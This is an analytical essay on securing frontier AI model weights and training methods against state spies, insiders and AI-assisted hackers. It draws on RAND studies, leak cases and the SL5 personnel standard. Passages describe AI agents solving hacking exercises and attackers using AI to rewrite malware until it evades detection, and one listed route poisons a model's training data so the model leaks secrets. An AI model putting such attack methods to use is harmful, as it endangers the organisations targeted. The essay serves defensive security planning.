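AI has probably made remote intrusion easier, most clearly for attackers with little skill. In an earlier study, RAND tested whether AI helped people with hacking exercises and found no statistically significant benefit. Participants almost never solved the harder exercises. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, researchers gave the same exercises to the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models running in Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models work on a computer by themselves. The models solved every exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking.

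In these exercises, called capture the flag, the hacker has to find a hidden piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable system. Each exercise has a known solution, and normally no security team is trying to stop the intruder, so the result doesn't mean that a novice with $20 could break into a frontier developer. It does suggest that human skill is no longer the main obstacle for some of the work, since people with AI assistance had failed at tasks that the AI later completed with little guidance.

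Anthropic found that AI carried out or coordinated large parts of most of the malicious operations the company had disrupted over eight months, often with people only overseeing the work, according to The Straits Times. One group's methods resembled those of Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian hackers whom the US government holds responsible for the SolarWinds breach. The group allegedly used AI at nearly every stage of a campaign against Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats. It also built a system that checked whether security software had detected its malware and rewrote the code until it passed. Anthropic sees only the attackers it catches using its models, so its report can't show how common such methods are among hackers in general.

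AI mostly lets a leading state attack more targets, try more often and replace detected malware faster with the same staff. In 2024, before these tools existed, its top-priority operations already had an estimated chance of success of over 80 percent with most of the digital methods. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix their own flaws, and nobody yet knows which side will benefit more. An air gap works in either case, because an attacker still needs a path to the machines.

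If encryption became easier to break, isolated networks that span several buildings would be at greater risk. According to Newsit, the NSA has warned that unpublished discoveries by AI companies seriously threaten the security of encryption, although US authorities said the danger was neither immediate nor general. A foreign service could record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. A site with full physical separation sends no such traffic, but the SL5 Standard's outer network does.

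### What spies do instead

The most direct evidence that spies switch methods when remote hacking fails comes from The Hague. In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, with equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks in the trunk of a rental car. The car was parked at a hotel next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which was then working on the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. US prosecutors, who charged the men that October, said the GRU sent such traveling teams when remote hacking had failed to capture a login or when the captured accounts didn't give enough access.

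This kind of operation is called close access. The Hague team was caught before it got what it wanted, and the failure hurt the GRU more than a failed phishing email would have. The Netherlands expelled the officers and published their names and photographs, and their captured equipment linked them to operations in other countries. Without diplomatic passports, they might have gone to prison.

The equipment in that car could not have attacked a cluster connected only by cable in a shielded room. A close-access team would have to get closer to the cluster or look for devices elsewhere, such as a laptop in a hotel room or a phone at an employee's home. The tools are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a device. It also mentions researchers who used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room by measuring electrical emissions.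 Many experts consider it infeasible to leak all of a model's weights through such emissions because the data rate is too low, but a stolen key may be enough to decrypt a copy obtained in another way. Most of the burden for the spies is in the trained people, their cover stories and the damage if they are caught.

An intelligence service can reduce those risks. RAND notes that a capable adversary can anonymously hire local criminals for a simple break-in. These risks also mostly disappear if the site is in the adversary's own country or in one where its agencies can operate freely. During Myanmar's 2021 coup, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. A developer that builds an isolated site abroad therefore has to trust the host government as well as its own guards.

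Getting into a well-guarded isolated site can take much more work. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, used at least four zero-days. According to a Yahoo News report cited by RAND, its planners also set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant with a USB drive, and attacked five suppliers beforehand. The security company ESET has identified 17 malware toolkits that used USB devices to attack air-gapped networks over 15 years, all with suspected links to states.

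Stuxnet was sabotage, so the attackers needed only to get a small program in. Someone stealing weights has to get terabytes out, through either a large leak in the isolation or a person who can carry a drive past the guards, so employees are the natural target.

RAND points out that intelligence officers can hide whom they work for when they recruit an engineer, and can choose a story that fits the engineer's beliefs. They might pose as transparency campaigners to an engineer who thinks the company is too secretive, or as a safety group to one who thinks AI is advancing too fast. They can also ask for a small favor, such as copying a harmless file, and then threaten to report it. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade, agreed to help because she opposed US policy in Central America. Spies have also worked inside technology companies, and US prosecutors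 accused a Motorola software engineer, Hanjuan Jin, of sending confidential material to China. Some insiders act without a recruiter, as Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira did when they took secrets from classified networks.

A recruited employee gives a spy service legitimate entry to the isolated room, which remote access can't. But recruitment is slow, because officers have to identify people with the right access, learn about their lives and approach them one by one. Anyone they approach may also report it. Placing a trained candidate in a job takes even longer, though RAND notes that states can draw on agents they trained years earlier for jobs at similar employers.

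A state can also tamper with servers, network equipment or cooling systems before they are delivered. This can affect many sites if a supplier serves many customers, and it puts fewer officers at risk than a break-in. However, the state has to know in advance where the equipment will go, and a device inside an isolated site still needs some way to send out the data it collects.

All of these routes are slower than hacking, riskier for the people involved and harder to repeat. Imposing these disadvantages on spies is a large part of an air gap's value to a developer. An ordinary state operation may move on to a company that is still connected, but an intelligence service that has made one particular model a national priority has more reason to accept them.

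### How the routes add up

If a thief can use several independent routes, the developer has to defend all of them. Suppose route *i* succeeds with probability pᵢ. The weights stay safe only if every route fails, so the chance of theft is one minus the product of the chances of failure:

P(theft) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)

The inputs below are invented to show how the formula works and are not estimates for any real company. Suppose that over some period a connected site faces a 0.50 chance of theft by remote intrusion, 0.15 by an insider and 0.05 through the supply chain. The chance that all three fail is 0.50 × 0.85 × 0.95, or about 0.40, so the chance of theft is about 0.60.

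| Situation | Remote | Insider | Supply chain | P(theft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected site | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Air gap, spy makes no change | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Air gap, spy doubles the insider chance | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

The air gap cuts the risk of theft by 37 percentage points, and the spy's response adds back 14. In this example, the chance of theft through an insider would have to rise from 0.15 to about 0.55 to cancel the gap's benefit. So a spy who switches to other routes can considerably weaken the case for isolation without defeating it. Even a perfect gap, which reduced the chance of remote theft to zero, would leave a 0.19 chance of theft, because the insider and supply chain routes would be as open as before.

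The formula also shows why vetting staff becomes more valuable after isolation. Cutting the chance that a thief recruits an insider from 0.15 to 0.05 reduces the risk of theft by about 9 percentage points at the isolated site, but only about 5 at the connected site, where a thief who fails to recruit anyone can often still hack in. A developer that spends its whole security budget on the air gap will therefore miss some of the cheapest reductions in risk.

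An attack with a 5 percent chance of success has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Remote attackers can try many times with little effort, and AI is reducing that effort further. But a spy who tries to recruit ten engineers risks one of them going to the security team. An air gap may therefore help more than a comparison of single attempts suggests, because it forces spies onto routes they can't try often.

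Real routes are not independent. The same careless management might leave both the network and the staff poorly protected, so that remote and insider attacks tend to succeed at the same companies. In that case the formula overstates the total risk. If the routes overlapped as much as their probabilities allow, the chance of theft would equal that of the likeliest route, which is 0.50 for the connected site and 0.15 for the isolated one. If no two routes ever succeeded together, the chances would add up to 0.70 and 0.25. Even with the doubled insider chance, the isolated site's risk could not exceed 0.40, which is below the connected site's minimum of 0.50. With these inputs, the air gap lowers the risk however the routes overlap.

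The formula doesn't account for one route making another easier. Hackers linked to China broke into the US government's personnel office and took tens of millions of security clearance forms, which ask about finances, relatives and foreign contacts. Such records are a good guide to who has access to secrets and who might be open to pressure. An AI company's personnel files, email and calendars usually stay on connected systems even if it trains its models behind an air gap, and a spy who can read them has a much better chance of finding the right employee to target.

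## Insiders on isolated networks: Manning, Snowden and Teixeira

Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira all took secrets from US government networks that were isolated from the internet. Each had a security clearance, a login and physical access, so the isolation that kept foreign hackers out did not stop them. Their cases are the best public evidence of how isolated networks fail against insiders.

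### Three leaks

Manning was an Army intelligence analyst at a base east of Baghdad. Her job gave her access to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for material classified up to Secret. Hundreds of thousands of people could use it, and the State Department had put diplomatic cables on it so that other agencies could read them. Manning copied more than 700,000 records, including about 250,000 cables and the military's incident reports from Iraq and Afghanistan. She saved them on rewritable discs, and soldiers at her workplace often brought in discs of music.

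Manning began sending the files to WikiLeaks in February 2010. The Army found out in late May only because she had confided online in a former hacker, who reported her. A court-martial sentenced her to 35 years in 2013. President Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017, and she left prison that May.

Snowden worked on NSA computers in Hawaii for two contractors, Dell and then Booz Allen Hamilton. As a systems administrator he could access many files unrelated to his tasks. A 2016 review by the House intelligence committee concluded that he began copying in bulk in July 2012 and removed 1.5 million documents. Snowden disputes the committee's account, and the number of documents he gave to journalists is uncertain. He flew to Hong Kong in May 2013. The first newspaper story appeared on June 5, and he identified himself four days later. US prosecutors charged him with espionage offenses,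 but he reached Russia, which gave him asylum and, in 2022, citizenship.

Teixeira maintained computer systems for an Air National Guard intelligence unit on Cape Cod. He held a Top Secret clearance and could use JWICS, the government's main Top Secret network. From early 2022 he posted classified information to a small group on Discord, a chat platform. At first he typed out what he had read, and later he took printed documents home and photographed them. He leaked hundreds of documents this way. The images spread to larger groups, the *New York Times* reported on them in April 2023, and the FBI arrested him a week later. He pleaded guilty, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

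### Access, monitoring and supervision

Manning, Snowden and Teixeira each carried the material out of the building. The government had let them read too much and had not watched them closely enough.

Manning could open a worldwide archive of diplomatic cables, although her work concerned Iraq. Her supervisors had seen her violent outbursts and recorded concerns about her mental state, but they left her access in place. Snowden's site in Hawaii had no up-to-date software for detecting leaks. Officials told Reuters in 2013 that the NSA had put off installing it there because the connection lacked the bandwidth to run it properly.

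Teixeira's colleagues saw what he was doing. *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed" to take action* (CBS News) reported that members of the unit failed to respond properly to at least four security incidents. Supervisors caught him taking notes on intelligence and told him to stop exploring material unrelated to his job. The Air Force inspector general found that some of those who knew the most deliberately held back details because they feared security officials would overreact. On night shifts he could print large amounts unsupervised.

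### What the government changed

After Manning's arrest, the Pentagon disabled writing to removable storage on most SIPRNet computers, and the State Department took its cable archive off the network. In October 2011, nine months before Snowden started copying documents, Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which required every agency with classified networks to run an insider-threat program. These programs combine computer logs, personnel records and reports from coworkers to find employees who may be about to leak or steal. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center still lists the order and the minimum standards that followed it among the core documents for this work.

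The NSA then required two people for sensitive administrator work, such as moving data onto portable drives. Its director said he would cut the number of systems administrators by about 90 percent. A 2016 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had not fully applied two-person control at its data centers or meaningfully reduced the number of people with privileged access. That same year the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another NSA contractor. Prosecutors said agents had seized 50 terabytes of digital material that he had gathered over two decades.

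After Teixeira's leak, the Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, relieved the wing's commander and reassigned the intelligence group's mission, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord* (2023). MeriTalk's *Air Force Details Data Access Reforms in Discord Leak Report* describes steps the Air Force set out to tighten access to classified data. The defense secretary ordered units to appoint officers to track Top Secret material, called for phone detectors in secure rooms, and set up an office to oversee user monitoring.

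Teixeira could still leak ten years after Snowden partly because the earlier reforms concentrated on bulk electronic copying. Blocking USB ports doesn't stop someone from reading a document and then printing or remembering it. Teixeira, a technician, could also open reports on JWICS that he didn't need for his work. Investigators used the network's activity logs to show that he had searched classified reporting for "leak" on the day the story broke, but nobody had acted on his earlier searches in time to stop him.

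Supervision was harder to reform than hardware. The Pentagon could disable disc drives across a whole network with one order, but an insider-threat program depends on people being willing to report a colleague they like, or one whose absence would leave a shift short. More than a million Americans hold Top Secret clearances, so thousands of local supervisors have to be willing to make such reports.

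### How far the analogy holds for model weights

Size is the biggest difference between these leaks and a theft of weights. *The Guardian*, which obtained Manning's 250,000 cables, described them as 1.6 gigabytes of text, less than a tenth of one percent of the size of a two-terabyte model. Copying such a model would take nearly 2,900 ordinary 700-megabyte compact discs. Printouts and photographs like Teixeira's would hold a negligible share of it.

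A small part of a model is also nearly worthless, while a single cable can be valuable. Suppose a security team investigates anyone who copies more than a gigabyte a day. A thief who stayed just under that limit could take all of Manning's cables in two days but would need more than five years to copy a two-terabyte model.

This protection disappears if staff can bring in storage devices and the company doesn't watch large transfers, because an administrator who can attach a drive to the right machine needs to copy the model only once. Martin's hoard was 25 times the size of a two-terabyte model, and he accumulated it while working for agencies with far more experience of secrecy than any AI company.

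An AI company's other secrets are much more like cables. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology for China's benefit. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters investigation published by NDTV, reports that conviction and draws partly on interviews with five people who know OpenAI's practices. They said anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, because most of the code was in one shared repository. Its size and complexity may once have protected it, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI said the repository contains neither model weights nor critical details of its models, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.

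Some secrets can be stolen without access to a computer network. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia, and accused him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing reported by NDTV, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that prosecutors had charged him under a recording law, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

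Mint also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have quickly hired thousands of people. Many of their employees are not US citizens, and China is a leading source of top AI researchers. OpenAI trains its staff with scenarios such as a spy who befriends an employee at a playground. This training may help honest employees recognize a spy's approach, but it does little to stop someone who already intends to steal.

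### The SL5 Standard's personnel rules

Thiergart and colleagues assign every position a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how close the job comes to protected models and critical infrastructure. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the long form that US clearance applicants complete about their past, finances and foreign ties. The company checks the answers against sources that a private employer can lawfully use, and repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

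| Level | Vetting | Obligations | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2: ordinary staff | Disclosure form and checks | Confidentiality agreement, acceptance of monitoring | Periodic criminal checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form and checks | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs | Closer than at SenL-2 |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and with references | Also give notice of travel and accept two-person approval | Closer than at SenL-3 |
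| SenL-5: custodians of the weights | Also interviews with the employee and with references | Also follow special handling rules and accept restrictions after leaving | Intensive, covering work on the most restricted systems |

Only people at SenL-5 may enter the isolated network's SCIF-like rooms unescorted, and two authorized people must be there at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and visiting technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the company logs what they do. Two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, must approve any operation on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing this approval rule with cryptography, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone.

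These rules address the failures in the three leaks fairly directly. A technician like Teixeira could not have spent a night shift alone with a printer, and an administrator like Snowden could not have copied protected weights on his own authority. But they only work if the second person pays attention and is willing to object. Two people who share every shift may become friends and start approving each other's requests without reading them. NIST's general security catalogue, which the draft builds on, advises organizations to consider rotating these duties to make collusion harder.

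Escorts could also become a serious burden, because researchers on the outer network would work in these rooms every day, as well as the custodians of the weights. With 300 researchers below SenL-5 and one escort for every five of them, the company would need 60 escorts on duty at a time. It could avoid this by promoting most researchers to SenL-5, but then the highest level would no longer be a small, closely watched group.

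### Whether private vetting can be enough

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure that private vetting is enough, so they suggest that the state help through contracts for classified work, information sharing and new legal powers. Companies can't easily get clearances for everyone who handles model weights because, according to RAND, a clearance requires a sponsoring federal agency and a job that needs classified information. An OpenAI job advertisement, *Personnel Security Specialist*, describes a team that obtains clearances for employees on classified government programs. A researcher who trains a commercial model doesn't qualify on that basis. Clearances are also generally open only to US citizens, which would exclude many of the people who build frontier models.

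A private investigator can check court records, former employers and credit history. Government investigators can also ask intelligence agencies whether the applicant's name has appeared in intercepted messages or a foreign recruiter's files. Lying on the government's form is a federal crime, while an applicant who lies on a company's form usually just loses the job.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* offered a possible way around this. It told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, and named help with vetting as one form of support, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. If an agency ran the checks and sent back only a recommendation, the company would benefit from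 secret information without seeing it. But a rejected employee might have no way to discover or challenge a mistake.

Manning, Snowden and Teixeira were all American citizens who had passed government vetting. Teixeira got his Top Secret clearance although, prosecutors said, his high school had suspended him a few years earlier over remarks about weapons and racial threats. These cases suggest that even a company with full access to government checks would need to limit what each person can reach and monitor how they use it. They don't prove that vetting is useless, because famous leaks can't show how many bad candidates it rejects.

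### Legal and hiring costs

Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, where a state law makes confidential screening difficult. An employer that hires an outside firm to screen a candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the investigation, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Senate testimony that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to its subject. It suggests that Congress override only those procedures, and only for defined sensitive AI jobs. Thiergart and colleagues also list as an open question whether employers can carry out the monitoring in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

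Excluding foreign nationals would be simpler to administer but probably much more disruptive. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required a license for any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, to use two of the company's models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide until the department lifted the controls on June 30.

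Just Security proposes matching vetting to the access a job gives. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists, while people who could move raw weights would face close scrutiny of their contacts and finances. This would burden fewer people than the draft's disclosure form for every employee, and it would leave most foreign researchers free to work. It might miss someone in a minor job who can persuade a colleague with more access to help.

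Companies also have to pay for the investigators. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) cites figures from the data company Revelio Labs showing that Anthropic's hiring for insider-threat work rose from 14 positions in 2025 to 33 in 2026, and OpenAI's from 9 to 22. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. These salaries are small beside the cost of a training run, but a former Secret Service agent told Huxiu's source that the companies still struggle to fill the jobs.

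### Objections to intensive monitoring

Spies are rare, so even an accurate monitoring system mostly flags innocent people. Suppose two of a company's 5,000 employees are spies, and its system flags 90 percent of spies and 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 52 people, about 50 of them innocent. If the company monitored only the 100 people with direct access to weights, the same system would flag about one innocent person. These numbers are invented, but the drop in false alarms is a reason to keep the most intrusive monitoring for a small group.

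Collecting a Private SF-86 from every employee creates another danger, because the company then holds a record of their debts, relatives and foreign contacts, the same kind of information as in the clearance forms stolen from the US government's personnel office. If the company keeps these files on its ordinary business network, a foreign recruiter could steal them and use them to choose which employees to approach, which is the risk the forms were meant to reduce.

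Many researchers also come from universities, where people discuss unfinished work freely. Former OpenAI researcher Will DePue wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to NDTV. A company that makes its staff work under escort may lose them to one that doesn't. This objection would be much weaker if every leading developer adopted the same rules, but no developer can make that happen alone.

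Monitoring can also discourage employees from raising legitimate concerns. The NIST catalogue lists disgruntled behavior and conflicts with coworkers among the patterns that often come before insider crimes. An employee who keeps telling managers that the company is unsafe may fit that description. In 2023 Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, wrote a memo warning that China could infiltrate the company, and shared it with board members. He later said that OpenAI gave him a formal warning over it and mentioned it when firing him in 2024. OpenAI said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. A reporting channel that bypasses the security team would reduce this risk, provided employees believed that the team wasn't reading their messages.

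## Algorithmic insights that leak through people

A common objection to air-gapping is that engineers carry the training methods in their heads. If those methods leak, a rival with enough chips can train an equally good model, and guarding the weights achieves little.

Two years after its study of weights, RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), which defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a new architecture, a better way of cleaning training data, or a trick that makes a finished model cheaper to run. Such insights are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year.

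### Why methods are hard to lock up

A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code on laptops, design documents, chat messages, slides and people's memories. Some are so bulky that a thief would have to copy the files, such as a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences.

Unfortunately, even the most valuable insights can be small. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, is simple enough for one expert to explain to another in conversation. Limits on outgoing data protect weights well, but they don't protect an idea that small.

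Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights. They took 38 from RAND's earlier list for weights and added six:

- learning secrets from former employees
- steering a conversation so that someone gives a secret away
- watching or listening from outside the building
- planting cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets

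Only the last of these involves tampering with a computer system, so an air gap has little effect on the other five. Spies have used such methods for decades. In 2004 Australian agents posing as aid workers planted listening devices in East Timor's cabinet room while the two countries were negotiating over oil.

Some older methods also become more dangerous. Electrical emissions, for example, could leak a few lines of code. An AI coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase may show employees code from projects they have no permission to see. Such leaks can happen on an isolated network too.

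The 20 experts RAND consulted around a workshop in May 2025 thought that even an amateur could exploit careless former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems. They consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat. These are judgments, not a count of real thefts. Only one of the 20 had expertise in AI research, so the group probably knew more about how secrets leak than about how researchers work.

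### RAND's five levels for insights

RAND's main remedy is compartmentalization, or dividing secrets among groups so that few people know all of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how it affects the efficiency of her company's secret training recipe. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At the second security level, the team that owns the recipe sends her only a summary of what she needs. At the third, the summary goes through a logged channel, and monitoring software flags it because the two groups have never exchanged material. A hacker who takes over her account then gets the summary but not the recipe.

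The five insight security levels (ISLs) are based on the same five classes of attacker as RAND's security levels for model weights. Each level includes the measures of the level below it.

| Level | Attacker | Typical measures | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, encrypted disks, monitoring of important devices | Small |
| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, security training, exit procedures for departing staff | Small |
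| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Compartments with codewords and their own confidentiality agreements, no personal devices or removable storage, monitoring of unusual behavior | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Standard state operations | Air-gapped networks for sensitive work, separate encryption keys for each compartment, no outside AI coding assistants, shielded rooms, searches at the exit | Changes how the company operates |
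| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations | Complete isolation, staff confined to one compartment, no remote work, government clearance or an equivalent, possibly housing on site | Security takes priority over convenience without exception |

RAND regards the first two levels as basic precautions that most companies could adopt quickly and many may already have. The third is similar to what defense contractors already do. The fourth and fifth could take years to prepare and might need government help. These two levels would also damage research more than the equivalent rules for protecting model weights, because they restrict everyone who knows a secret, wherever that person is. At ISL5, a researcher in one of the most sensitive compartments could not work in another, although good ideas often come from combining two areas.

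RAND's experts largely agreed that defending against states requires strong, expensive measures, but disagreed about whether a given company's secrets were worth the expense. RAND leaves that choice to the developer, which might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second. Protecting the insights still depends partly on protecting the weights, because a thief who studies stolen weights can work out some of the methods that produced them.

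### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026, joined the company in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centers. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. The original indictment alleged that he copied text into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

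The files covered Google's AI chips, a custom networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They dealt more with building a training cluster than with designing a model, but a rival training its own model needs to know how to do both. Prosecutors gave different counts at different times. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500 files, while NDTV Profit cites a 2025 indictment that alleged more than 1,000.

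While still at Google, Ding took part in investor meetings for Rongshu, a Chinese startup that had offered him the job of chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded a company in China, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. In one document, Zhisuan cited experience with Google's platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he told Google about neither company, and that an intern used his badge to make it look as if he was in the office while he was in China.

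The jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that on August 20 federal judge Vince Chhabria threw out part of the verdict. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, during the period in question, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret convictions stood. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000.

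Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, which consists of five Chinese entities according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

An air gap around Google's internal documents would have blocked Ding's theft, because the files left over the network. He could not have memorized more than 2,000 pages of technical material, but he could still have taken a job in China and used what he remembered. The law was also a weak deterrent. The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which Chhabria exceeded, whereas Teixeira received 15 years for leaking classified documents. None of these accounts reports that Zhisuan built the system it proposed, so the case is little evidence of how much stolen methods help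 the thief.

### What a rival with few chips gains

Defenders of isolating weights reply that a thief who steals weights gets the benefit of the computing work as well as the ideas. A thief who steals a method can build better models but still has to train them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more valuable than any single model because a developer can reuse them across generations of models. They add that an insight helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

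Many Chinese developers are short of chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. Epoch doubts that copying other companies' innovations can make up for a tenfold shortage. Even a rival that learned a method the day a model was released would need perhaps three months to train a new model with it, while the leader moved further ahead.

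Suppose the leading developer has 100 units of compute a year. It uses 20 for the final training run of its best model and 80 for experiments and running models. A rival has 10 units and divides them the same way, so its final run gets 2. Its methods are half as efficient, so those 2 units achieve what the leader achieves with 1. The leader's final run therefore has 20 times as much effective compute as the rival's.

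RAND's growth figures can turn these values into time. Better algorithms have made computing about three times as productive each year, and the computing used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold each year. Together that is a factor of 15. If the rival improves at this pace without stealing anything, the theft saves it

months saved = 12 × ln(gain) / ln(15)

where the gain is the value of its best model after the theft divided by the value before.

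| What the rival steals | Value of its best model | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Weights only | 20 | 13 |
| Insights only | 2 to 6 | 3 to 8 |
| Both | 20 to 26 | 13 to 14 |

If the rival gets only the weights, it has the leader's model at once. Training that model with its own methods would have taken 40 units of computing, which is four years of work for its present computers at full capacity. But its methods improve only by what it can learn from studying the weights, so it falls behind again when the leader finishes its next model.

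A rival that steals only the insights gets nothing on the first day, but its next training run is worth 2 instead of 1. The value rises to 6 if the methods also let it move half of its other computing work into the training run. It can reuse the methods for later models until they are out of date.

A rival with both the stolen model and the leader's methods starts from the model and uses the methods to improve it. The upper figure of 26 assumes that the value of further training simply adds to the value of the model, which is generous.

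The objection to isolating weights is strongest when the rival has as many chips as the leader. The rival's own model would then be worth 10, and stealing either the weights or the insights would let it catch up. The insights would be more valuable because they would also help with the next model. For a rival with a tenth of the chips, the weights would save far more time than the insights would. Epoch thinks US export controls and slow growth in Chinese chip production make the computing gap unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but it is much less sure about the longer run. If those controls fail, protecting methods will become more important relative to protecting weights.

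### Open models limit what stolen weights are worth

The example leaves out that the rival can download a good model for free. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. When progress is fifteenfold a year, four months of it is a factor of about 2.5, so the rival could start with an open model worth 8. Stealing the leader's weights would then save it four months instead of 13.

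A thief's lead lasts at most until open models catch up with the stolen one, so by this reasoning a developer that spends heavily on an air gap is protecting a few months' advantage. Those months have commercial value, but open models can already do much of the same work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the Chinese open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

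There are several reasons to think that the real limit is higher than four months:

- **Benchmarks may flatter open models.** *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.
- **The gap is larger in hacking.** Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October 2026. This is one of the abilities a foreign intelligence service would want most. Anthropic's chief executive gave a similar figure in May, when he put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).
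- **The lag could grow.** The pseudonymous writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that such figures usually look backward, to when the best models had the ability that the followers have now. A thief gains the time until the followers reach the stolen model. The two are equal only if the lag stays the same.
- **Developers have unreleased models.** Epoch compares models that people can use. A thief who takes a model six months before its release gains those months as well.

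Open developers could also stop publishing their weights, and Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has recently leaned toward doing so. China's government could still use Chinese companies' closed models. Epoch found that Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

The limit does not hold if the stolen model speeds up the thief's own research. A thief who used a four-month advantage to do eight months' work would still be ahead after open models had matched the stolen one. In April 2026 Epoch judged that AI's contribution to AI research was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies of the model, so the leader would still gain more from it, but the rival would progress faster than it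 could with an open model. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 Standard for this situation, in which the value of stolen weights is much harder to bound.

Stolen weights have another use that doesn't depend on how good open models are. If an army or a bank relies on a particular model, a foreign state with a copy can search in private for inputs that make the model fail.

### How quickly insights age, and which ones isolation protects

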